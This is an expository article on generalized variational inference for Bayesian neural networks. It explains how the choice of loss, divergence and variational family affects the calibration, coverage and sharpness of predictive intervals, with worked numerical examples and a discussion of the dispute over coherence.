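# Generalized variational inference for Bayesian neural networks and the calibration of its predictive intervals

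## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does a calibrated interval mean?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. A BNN that estimates house prices returns a distribution over prices rather than one number, and this distribution gives intervals such as 280,000 to 340,000 with 95% probability. These intervals are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of them contain the actual price. Generalized variational inference (GVI), which Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas introduced in 2019, is one way of finding a distribution over the weights. Whether its intervals are calibrated depends on how it finds that distribution and on what exactly "95%" refers to.

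### From weights to a distribution over predictions

A neural network is a function $f_w(x)$ with weights $w$. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as a house's room count and the local crime rate. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds constant offsets and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function. Even small networks have many weights. The Boston housing data, a common test case, has 13 inputs, and researchers usually fit it with a network that has one hidden layer of 50 units. The hidden layer has 700 weights and offsets and the output layer has 51, for a total of 751.

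In regression, where the outcome $y$ is a number, the usual assumption is that the outcome equals the network's output plus random noise:

$$y = f_w(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The assumption determines the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, the probability density of the observed data $\mathcal{D}$ given weights $w$. Ordinary training searches for the single $w$ with the highest likelihood, which under Gaussian noise of constant variance is the same as minimising squared error. It returns one setting of the 751 numbers in $w$ and no information about the many other settings that fit nearly as well.

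The Bayesian treatment keeps them. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before anyone has looked at the data. The default is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight, though Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that no theory favours this choice, and that it is hard to see what a distribution over weights implies about the functions the network computes. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the data have come in:

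$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$, called the evidence, makes the posterior integrate to one. To predict the outcome $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

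$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe this average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

Neither integral can be computed directly for a neural network. In a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the integrand is Gaussian in $w$, so the integral has a closed form. In a network, the weights pass through nonlinear functions and multiply one another across layers, so no closed form exists. Integrating over a grid is also infeasible, because even ten values per weight would require $10^{751}$ evaluations for the small housing network.

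One way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Its estimates approach the exact answer as the number of steps grows, but it takes a lot of computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the variant used as a gold standard for BNNs, needs several gradient computations over the whole data set for every proposed step.

### Standard variational inference

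Variational inference (VI) replaces the integral by a search. It fixes a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of simple distributions over the weights and looks for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. "Closest" refers to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid\mathcal{D})\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\big],$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric: swapping $q$ and the posterior gives a different number.

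At first sight this is no help, because the formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule for it gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid\mathcal{D})\big) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big)\Big\}.$$

The intractable $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $q$, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the expression in braces, which involves only the likelihood, the prior and $q$. This expression is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) explain the name in *Variational Inference* using the same equation. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed the log evidence.

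The expected log-likelihood is high when $q$ puts its probability on weights that fit the data, and the KL term grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Maximising the expected log-likelihood minus the KL term is the same as minimising an expected loss plus a divergence from the prior. GVI keeps this form but allows other losses and divergences.

The family $\mathcal{Q}$ remains to be chosen. Most BNNs use the mean-field family, which treats every weight as independent of the others:

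$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid m_j, s_j^2).$$

Each weight then needs a mean and a standard deviation, so the housing network has 1,502 numbers to fit instead of 751. Fitting them takes little compute, but the family cannot represent correlations between weights, which are common in real posteriors.

Blei and colleagues illustrate this with a posterior over two correlated parameters, shaped like a long thin ellipse. The best mean-field approximation has the right mean but too little variance in each parameter. The cause is the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing places where the posterior has some. So $q$ shrinks to fit the narrow width of the ellipse. If both parameters have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the optimal mean-field variances are $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

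VI generally understates the variance of the weights, but the effect on a prediction depends on the input, so not every predictive interval comes out too narrow. For example, a toy model with these two parameters might output $w_1 + w_2$ at one input and $w_1 - w_2$ at another. At the first input, the output's variance is 3.8 under the true posterior but only 0.38 under the approximation. At the second, the true variance is 0.2 and the approximation still gives 0.38, nearly double. Blei and colleagues also cite experiments in which VI's predictive densities were good despite the understated variance.

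### Where the width of an interval comes from

The variance of a new outcome splits into two parts. With constant noise it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(f_w(x_*)\big) + \sigma^2,$$

the spread of the network's output across plausible weights plus the noise variance. The literature calls the output spread "epistemic" uncertainty, since more data can reduce it, and the noise "aleatoric". In practice, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, set out, one draws a number of weight settings from $q$, computes the output for each, takes the variance of those outputs and adds the noise variance. If the network also predicts a noise variance for each input, the average of those predictions over the draws takes the place of $\sigma^2$.

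Suppose that at some input the outputs average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Variances add, so the total variance is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, a standard deviation of 0.5. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the 95% interval is $2.0 \pm 0.98$, or 1.02 to 2.98. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 0.7 and an interval of $\pm 1.37$, which is too wide. With unlimited data the 0.3 would shrink towards zero but the 0.4 would remain, so the interval would narrow to $\pm 0.78$.

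The output spread and the noise add as squares, so the larger one dominates the total. This limits what we can learn about the posterior from an interval for new observations. If a poor approximation halved the output spread to 0.15, the interval would narrow only to $\pm 0.84$ and would still contain about 91% of new observations. Errors in the two parts can also cancel. For example, an output spread of 0.14 with noise of 0.48 gives the same total of 0.5. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) objects to the field's usual tests because a good score on held-out observations does not show whether each part of the variance is right.

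### Credible, prediction and confidence intervals

The $\pm 0.98$ above is a prediction interval, which should contain a new observation. The output spread alone gives $\pm 0.59$, a credible interval for the network's mean output, which leaves out the noise. Both are legitimate, but even if every modelling assumption were correct, the $\pm 0.59$ interval would contain only about 76% of new observations. Anyone who mistook it for a prediction interval would wrongly conclude that the network was overconfident. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for symbolic regression (the search for formulas that fit data), defines both kinds of interval and distinguishes between them.

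Confidence intervals belong to frequentist statistics, which treats the true function as fixed and the data as random. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) explains that if we repeatedly sample new data, retrain the network and construct a new 95% confidence interval, the intervals contain the true function value in 95% of the repetitions. A credible interval treats the data as fixed and the unknown quantity as random. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with 95% posterior probability, so that probability is only as reliable as the prior and the likelihood.

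| Interval | Should contain | What the probability refers to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible interval for the mean | the network's mean output | the posterior, given the data at hand | ±0.59 |
| Prediction interval | a new observation | the posterior predictive distribution | ±0.98 |
| Confidence interval | the true function value | repetitions of the whole experiment | not available from one posterior |

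Papers on neural networks often use "confidence interval" for all three kinds of interval. Readers can usually tell which one an author means by checking whether the width includes the noise variance and whether the test compares the interval with observations or with a known true function.

Bayesian intervals are not generally guaranteed to have frequentist coverage. Haußmann and colleagues note that a credible interval achieves its stated coverage on average over parameters drawn from the prior, which is a weaker property than achieving it for every possible true parameter. Using an approximate posterior further weakens the link between an interval's stated level and its frequentist coverage. Researchers still judge Bayesian intervals by the frequentist standard, because a user who acts on a 95% interval wants it to be right 95% of the time.

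### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The nominal coverage of an interval is its stated probability. The observed coverage is the share of test cases that it actually contains. For $n$ test points with intervals running from $L(x_i)$ to $R(x_i)$,

$$\text{observed coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{L(x_i) \le y_i \le R(x_i)\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the observation lies inside and 0 if not. Some papers call this the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. An observed coverage below the nominal one means intervals that are too narrow, the usual sense of "overconfident".

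Such a count is impossible for credible intervals on real data, because nobody knows the true function. Even on simulated data, one data set is not enough. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a straight line through the origin, $y = ax$ plus noise, with a perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the slope $a$. If that interval contains the true slope, the interval for the line contains the true line at every nonzero input. Otherwise, it misses the line at all of them. The fraction of test points covered is therefore 100% or 0%, never 95%. Coverage of new observations is easier to test, since each one has fresh noise.

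*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) defines a method as calibrated if its observed coverage equals its nominal coverage at every level. A method can have correct coverage at one level and incorrect coverage at others. For example, suppose outcomes are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the predictive distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.485. The 95% interval is $\pm 0.95$ and contains 95% of outcomes, but the 50% interval is $\pm 0.33$ and contains only 33%. A study that reports only the 95% level would miss this error, so a calibration curve plots observed against nominal coverage over the whole range of levels.

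For a one-dimensional toy problem, Haußmann and colleagues drew such curves for four methods, including a mean-field BNN trained with standard VI. All four came close to the nominal levels on test points within the range of the training data, but departed from them when the test set also included points beyond that range. Calibration therefore depends on the population of test cases as well as the method.

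Calibration also describes average coverage across inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues simulate data whose noise varies with the input and fit a single noise level that is right on average. The 68% intervals are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, but 65% of all observations fall inside them, which is close enough to 68% that the overall coverage doesn't reveal the problem.

A method can also achieve the right coverage with intervals too wide to be informative. Suppose the true function varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. A network that has learned the function well and has almost no uncertainty left in its weights gives 95% intervals of about $\pm 0.78$. A method that ignores the input and always predicts the overall average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9 + 0.16} \approx 3.03$, gives intervals of about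 $\pm 5.93$. If the function values follow a normal distribution, both methods are calibrated at every level, but the second can't tell one case from another. A BNN can behave like the second method if the divergence from the prior is weighted too heavily in training. The weights can then stay near the prior, so that the output hardly responds to the input and a large fitted noise variance accounts for the remaining variation.

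The example adapts one from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007). They compared an ideal weather forecaster with a "climatological" one who issues the same long-run distribution every day. The standard check for calibration is a histogram of where each observation falls within its forecast distribution, and over 10,000 simulated days it looked equally good for both. They therefore also considered sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, which depends only on the forecasts themselves. Among calibrated forecasts, "the sharper the better". For intervals, the natural measure of sharpness is average width, which *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) reports next to coverage for 95% prediction intervals. Width alone is not enough to judge a method, since a method can always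 produce narrow intervals that miss the observations.

### NLL and RMSE

Most papers on BNNs report neither coverage nor width. Their two standard scores are the root mean square error (RMSE) and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), both lower for better predictions:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathcal{D}),$$

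where $\hat{y}_i$ is the point prediction. RMSE ignores uncertainty altogether. NLL takes in the whole predictive distribution and is a proper score, meaning that on average no forecast beats the true distribution. It therefore catches the vague forecaster. In the setting of Gneiting and colleagues, where the daily mean varies with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, the ideal forecaster's expected NLL is 1.42 and the climatological one's is 1.77.

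A good NLL is still no evidence of good coverage, because accuracy can buy it. For a normal predictive distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score at one point is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Ranking methods by average NLL can favor an overconfident one. Suppose one method's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0, and it predicts that standard deviation correctly. Its average NLL is 1.42, and its 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes. A second method's errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but it predicts 0.4. Its average NLL is better, at 1.13, but its 95% intervals cover only 81% of outcomes.

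In some published results, it is hard to tell whether a higher likelihood comes from better point predictions or better intervals. Many papers follow a benchmark by Hernández-Lobato and Adams, which reports RMSE and log-likelihood on ten regression data sets over repeated random splits into training and test data. On this benchmark, Gal and Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units at prediction time, matched or beat two earlier methods in likelihood on all ten data sets. Sluijterman and colleagues observe that it also had the lower RMSE on nine of them, so the likelihood gain may come more from the point predictions than from the intervals.

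## What does generalized variational inference change in Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule is usually written as the prior multiplied by the likelihood. It can also be written as a search for the distribution over the weights that minimizes expected loss plus divergence from the prior. This search gives the ordinary posterior if the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the divergence is KL and the search covers every distribution. Generalized variational inference (GVI) keeps the search but allows other losses, other divergences and a smaller set of distributions.

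### Bayes' rule as a minimization

Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss that the weights $w$ incur on observation $i$. In standard Bayesian inference, $\ell_i(w) = -\log p(y_i\mid x_i, w)$. The posterior is then the solution of

$$p(\cdot\mid\mathcal{D}) = \arg\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

where $q$ ranges over all distributions on the weights. Csiszár and, independently, Donsker and Varadhan proved this in 1975, and Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988.

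The proof is the ELBO calculation in reverse, with a general loss in place of the negative log-likelihood. Let $Z = \int p(w)\,e^{-\sum_i \ell_i(w)}\,dw$ and assume that it is finite. Both terms of the objective are expectations under $q$, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_i \ell_i(w)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)\,e^{-\sum_i \ell_i(w)}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z}\,p\,e^{-\sum_i \ell_i}\Big) - \log Z.$$

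Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, the minimizer is $p(w)\,e^{-\sum_i \ell_i(w)}/Z$. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, this is Bayes' rule.

The proof doesn't require $\ell_i$ to come from a likelihood. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) uses this freedom to update beliefs about quantities such as a median without modeling the full distribution of the data. For a median, the loss is the absolute distance $|w - y_i|$. Researchers call the resulting distribution a generalized Bayesian or Gibbs posterior.

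Without the KL divergence term in the minimization, the best $q$ would put all its probability on the weights with the lowest total loss. The posterior's uncertainty therefore comes entirely from the divergence, and changing the divergence changes how spread out the posterior is.

### The Rule of Three

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, treat the loss, the divergence and the set of distributions as three separate choices. Their "Rule of Three" defines a posterior as

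$$P(\ell, D, \Pi) = \arg\min_{q\in\Pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w)\Big] + D(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is any divergence, meaning a function that is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals the prior, and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions in the search. GVI is the case in which $\Pi$ is a family $\mathcal{Q}$ that a computer can describe with finitely many numbers, such as the mean-field family. Several older methods are also special cases:

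| Method | Loss | Divergence from the prior | Set of distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | negative log-likelihood | KL | all |
| Generalized Bayes | any | KL | all |
| Tempered Bayes | negative log-likelihood | KL multiplied by a constant above 1 | all |
| Standard VI | negative log-likelihood | KL | a family $\mathcal{Q}$ |
| GVI | any | any | a family $\mathcal{Q}$ |

Two axioms lead to this form. The first requires a posterior to minimize an objective that increases with the expected loss on the data and with the divergence from the prior. The second requires the objective to combine these two quantities in the same way for every loss, divergence and data set. It also requires that minimizing the objective gives the ordinary posterior when the divergence is KL and the search covers all distributions. Since the KL case adds the two quantities, every other case has to add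 them too. Haußmann and colleagues place GVI in a growing field called "post-Bayes", which loosens the restrictions of Bayes' rule while keeping its general approach.

The objective averages the loss over weight settings rather than scoring the averaged prediction. *Predictive variational inference* (2024) builds an alternative method on this difference. Suppose $q$ gives equal probability to two weight settings, one predicting 1 and the other −1, with noise variance 1, and the outcome is 1. The two negative log-likelihoods are 0.92 and 2.92, so the average loss in GVI with the usual loss is 1.92. The averaged predictive distribution has a negative log-likelihood of 1.49. The GVI objective therefore doesn't reward a distribution for improving predictions by spreading its probability over several settings, and it doesn't directly reward a good predictive width.

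### Three assumptions and the choices that relax them

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the ordinary posterior is the right target only if three assumptions hold, and that deep learning violates all of them.

The prior should express the modeller's best judgement, but the default Gaussian prior for a BNN does not. It has a single peak, although many different weight settings fit equally well, and it treats the weights as independent, although good values in one layer depend on those in the next. Better priors exist but need more computation. A poor prior also matters more in a network than in a small model, because the weights often outnumber the observations. GVI lets the modeller change the divergence $D$, which controls how strongly and in what way the prior constrains the result.

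The likelihood should describe how the data arose for some setting of the weights. Outliers and irregular noise break this assumption, and more data do not fix the problem. A flexible network does not fix it either, because adding weights to fit the irregularities gives the prior more influence. When the assumption fails, GVI can change the loss.

Finally, Bayes' rule assumes unlimited computing power. GVI builds the computational limit into the problem through $\Pi$, the set of allowed posteriors. When $\Pi = \mathcal{Q}$, the best distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ is the solution to that problem rather than an approximation to a posterior that nobody can compute.

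The authors call this division of labour modularity. Their theorem states that, with the data, the prior and $\Pi$ fixed, making inference robust to a wrong model requires changing the loss, while making it robust to a wrong prior, or changing the amount of uncertainty around the same target, requires changing the divergence. The target is the weight setting with the lowest expected loss in the population, so neither $D$ nor $\Pi$ affects it. The proof assumes that a change of loss preserves the target only if it adds a constant, which has no effect, or multiplies the loss by a constant, which is equivalent to rescaling $D$.

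That last step is too strong, because changing the loss can alter the uncertainty without moving the target. The authors note that the robust losses described below have the same target as the log-likelihood when the model is correct, but these losses generally give a posterior of a different width. The theorem's other claim, that changing $D$ does not move the target, still holds.

### Robust losses

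The negative log-likelihood is sensitive to outliers because it grows without limit as an observation becomes less probable. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, trace this sensitivity to the divergence that Bayes' rule implicitly minimizes between the data-generating distribution and the model. This is also a KL divergence, and it is infinite if the model gives zero density to events that happen. If the model is wrong, a single corrupted observation can move the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth.

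The remedy is a loss derived from a less sensitive divergence between data and model. Knoblauch and colleagues recommend two, from the beta-divergence and the gamma-divergence:

$$\ell^{\beta}(w, y) = -\frac{p(y\mid w)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1} + \frac{I_\beta(w)}{\beta}, \qquad \ell^{\gamma}(w, y) = -\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid w)^{\gamma-1}}{I_\gamma(w)^{(\gamma-1)/\gamma}},$$

where $I_c(w) = \int p(y\mid w)^c\,dy$. Both approach the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, as $\beta$ or $\gamma$ falls to 1.

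With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the integral in the beta loss does not depend on the network's output, so only the first term affects the fit. Under the log-likelihood, an observation pulls the output towards itself in proportion to its distance. Under the beta loss, this pull is multiplied by $p(y\mid w)^{\beta-1}$. For $\beta = 1.1$, this factor is 0.95 for an observation one noise standard deviation away and 0.04 for one eight standard deviations away, relative to an observation exactly on the prediction. The distant observation therefore pulls less than the near one, although under the log-likelihood it would pull eight times as hard.

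In an earlier application, the same group looked for boundaries between rock layers in measurements taken while drilling a well. Standard Bayesian updating detected false boundaries that the beta loss avoided. The beta loss is somewhat less precise when the model is correct. For standardized data, the authors suggest $\beta$ or $\gamma$ between 1.01 and 1.1.

A robust loss can also make prediction intervals cover too few outcomes. Suppose that one outcome in twenty is a far outlier, in both the training data and future data, and that a robust loss fits the other nineteen perfectly. The 95% intervals would then contain 95% of the ordinary outcomes and almost none of the outliers, which is about 90% overall. A robust loss improves coverage only if the outliers are errors that the user doesn't need to predict.

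### The Rényi alpha-divergence

To change how the prior constrains the posterior, Knoblauch and colleagues compared several divergences on a small linear regression and preferred the Rényi alpha-divergence:

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\log\int q(w)^{\alpha}\,p(w)^{1-\alpha}\,dw, \qquad \alpha\neq 0, 1.$$

It tends to the KL divergence as $\alpha$ tends to 1. Rényi's original definition has $1/(\alpha-1)$ in front, without the extra $1/\alpha$, so the same value of $\alpha$ gives a different divergence in papers that use different versions.

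When the posterior is narrower than the prior, as it usually is, values of $\alpha$ below 1 penalize departures from the prior more than KL does, and values above 1 penalize them less. The paper states this ordering without the condition, but the ordering reverses when the posterior is wider than the prior. For example, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and $q = \mathcal{N}(0, 1.5)$, the divergence is 0.072 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.047 for KL.

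**A one-parameter example.** Consider a network reduced to a single weight $w$, which is also its output. The prior is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and there are ten observations with noise variance 1 and a sample mean of 0. By symmetry the best normal $q$ has mean 0, so only its variance $v$ is unknown. The expected loss is $10v/2$ plus a constant. For two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances $v$ and 1, the definition gives

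$$D_\alpha = -\frac{1}{2\alpha}\log v - \frac{1}{2\alpha(\alpha-1)}\log\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)v\big).$$

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero yields

$$10\alpha = \frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)v}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the solution is $v = 1/11$, the exact Bayesian answer. The table compares it with a smaller and a larger $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Posterior variance | 95% credible interval for the output | 95% prediction interval |
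|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.148 | ±0.75 | ±2.10 |
| 1 (standard Bayes) | 0.091 | ±0.59 | ±2.05 |
| 2 | 0.049 | ±0.43 | ±2.01 |

Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 nearly halves the width of the credible interval but narrows the prediction interval by less than 5%, because most of the prediction interval's width comes from the noise. Under the exact posterior, the "95%" credible intervals contain 98.8% of the probability at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 84.9% at $\alpha = 2$, while the prediction intervals contain 95.6% and 94.5%. Those last two coverages would be hard to distinguish with 1,000 test outcomes, since the standard error of an observed coverage near 95% would be 0.7 percentage points. Good coverage of new observations is therefore weak evidence that $\alpha$ is well chosen. The choice of $\alpha$ affects the prediction interval more where data are sparse and the output spread is larger than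 the noise.

The same example shows what robustness to a wrong prior means. Suppose the sample mean is 10 instead of 0, so the data lie ten prior standard deviations from the prior mean. Without a prior, the data would give an interval of 10 ± 0.62.

| Divergence | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL (standard Bayes) | 9.09 | 8.50 to 9.68 |
| KL multiplied by 1.74 | 8.52 | 7.76 to 9.27 |
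| Rényi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 9.55 | 6.04 to 13.05 |
| Rényi, $\alpha = 2$ | 9.52 | 9.28 to 9.76 |

The factor of 1.74 gives KL the same posterior variance as $\alpha = 0.5$ when the sample mean is 0. When the prior is wrong, the reweighted KL pulls the mean further from the data, while the Rényi divergence keeps it close to the data and widens the interval. This agrees with the authors' finding that a larger weight on KL gives wider intervals but makes the results more sensitive to the prior. They also tested a mixture model with 50 observations and up to 250 dimensions. Under a badly placed prior, $\alpha = 0.5$ gave far better estimates and uncertainty than KL, and under a good prior it had no visible disadvantage.

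Here, though, the robust interval is more than five times as wide as the one from the data alone. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the posterior interval covers the right value, 10, because it is so wide. At $\alpha = 2$ the posterior mean is almost as close to the data, but the interval is too narrow to include 10.

A divergence with an upper limit can make the posterior overconfident. The ordinary alpha-divergence, which lacks the logarithm, cannot exceed $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is 4 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Once the divergence is near its limit, narrowing the posterior further adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the authors' regression with 25 observations, the posterior at $\alpha = 0.5$ was practically a single point, and they recommend an unbounded $D$.

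Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, found an advantage in the same property. They proved that with a bounded divergence, such as total variation, the GVI posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss as data accumulate, whatever the prior, provided that the loss and the family meet certain conditions. This is compatible with the regression result, because the theorem concerns where the posterior ends up with unlimited data, and its width can still be misleading with 25 observations. Limiting the penalty stops a bad prior from dominating, but it also removes the pressure that keeps the posterior from shrinking too early.

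### Why standard VI counts as optimal

In the minimization form, standard VI minimizes the same sum as the exact posterior, but only over $\mathcal{Q}$, so no member of $\mathcal{Q}$ gives a lower value than the standard VI posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts the Bayesian objective and has to stay within $\mathcal{Q}$ should use standard VI.

This is a limited sense of "optimal". In the thin-ellipse example of Blei and colleagues, standard VI gave variances of 0.19 where the true ones were 1, yet its answer is optimal by this criterion. The generalized VI authors accept that other approximations often perform better in practice. They argue that those methods implicitly pursue a more suitable objective, and they propose choosing such an objective explicitly.

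Divergence VI (DVI) takes another route. It looks for the $q$ closest to the exact posterior under a divergence other than KL:

$$q_{\mathrm{DVI}} = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} D\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\mathcal{D})\big).$$

With KL, this objective splits into an expected loss and a divergence from the prior, as in the ELBO. With other divergences it generally does not, so DVI falls outside the Rule of Three. In *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019), the first version of the paper, Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas wrote that alternative approximations "violate these axioms". The abstract of the 2022 version no longer includes that claim, though the paper still excludes DVI from the framework.

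A practical drawback of DVI is that it can move the centre of the posterior as well as change its width. One experiment used 100 observations simulated from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means 0 and 2. Swapping the two means leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the exact posterior has two equally good peaks, but distributions in the family $\mathcal{Q}$ can have only one. Standard VI and GVI with the Rényi divergence each produced a posterior centred on one of the peaks. DVI with the Rényi divergence at $\alpha = 0.5$ centred its posterior on a locally worst pair of means, and its predictions missed both components of the mixture.

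The example favours GVI because settling on either peak gives good predictions. A distribution that covers only one of the two peaks is also wrong for someone who wants a faithful summary of the whole posterior. The choice between GVI and DVI depends on whether the user wants the exact posterior.

### The dispute over coherence

Bayes' rule has a property that GVI gives up. Processing the data in two batches, with the posterior from the first batch serving as the prior for the second, leads to the same result as processing all the data at once. Bissiri and colleagues call this coherence and require it of any valid update. If $\psi(\ell, p)$ is the distribution that results from updating the prior $p$ with the loss $\ell$, coherence means that

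$$\psi\big(\ell_2, \psi(\ell_1, p)\big) = \psi(\ell_1 + \ell_2, p).$$

Multiplying by $e^{-\ell_1}$ and then by $e^{-\ell_2}$ is the same as multiplying by $e^{-(\ell_1+\ell_2)}$, so generalized Bayesian posteriors satisfy the condition for any loss. Conversely, KL is provably the only member of a broad class called g-divergences that makes the minimization coherent. Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations*, describe coherence as necessary. For this reason, *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), which examines robust losses, says that the order of the data does not matter in updates with KL to the prior.

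The Rényi divergence is the logarithm of a g-divergence (up to constants), not a g-divergence itself, but the one-parameter example shows directly that it is incoherent. The table gives the posterior variance when the ten observations, all set to 0 for simplicity, arrive in batches and each posterior becomes the next prior.

| $\alpha$ | All ten at once | Two batches of five | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
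| 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.077 |

The same data and starting prior give different credible intervals depending on how the user splits the data into batches. Smaller batches move the result closer to the Bayesian posterior, because each update changes the distribution only slightly, and this version of the Rényi divergence almost equals KL when two distributions are nearly identical. A user who chose $\alpha = 0.5$ for its wider intervals would gradually lose the extra width by updating after every observation.

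Knoblauch and colleagues reply that coherence is a reasonable demand only if the prior is sound and computing power is unlimited. Those assumptions correspond to choosing KL and searching over all distributions, which together produce the multiplicative update. They argue that GVI, which is meant for cases where the assumptions fail, need not preserve a property that follows from them.

The point about computing is persuasive because standard VI has the same defect. A mean-field approximation discards correlations after the first batch, and the second update can't recover them. *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference* (2024) observes that practitioners avoid the problem by refitting the approximation to all the data instead of updating the old one. Refitting also avoids the problem in GVI, because the total loss is a sum, so a fit to all the data from the original prior doesn't depend on their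 order.

The point about the prior is weaker. Bayes' rule is coherent even with a bad prior, so a bad prior doesn't by itself justify giving up coherence. It can justify wanting to limit the prior's influence, which the Rényi divergence does, but the resulting updates are not coherent. The variational family doesn't cause the incoherence in the one-parameter example, because it contains the exact posterior. A richer family makes standard VI depend less on how the data are split into batches, but GVI with a Rényi divergence still depends on the split even when the family contains the exact posterior.

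*Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference* (Husain and Knoblauch, 2022) offers a justification that does not rely on coherence. It shows that minimizing loss plus divergence is equivalent to a game against an adversary who perturbs the loss, with the prior determining the penalty for each perturbation. This holds for both GVI and Bayes' rule, so each protects against some worst case.

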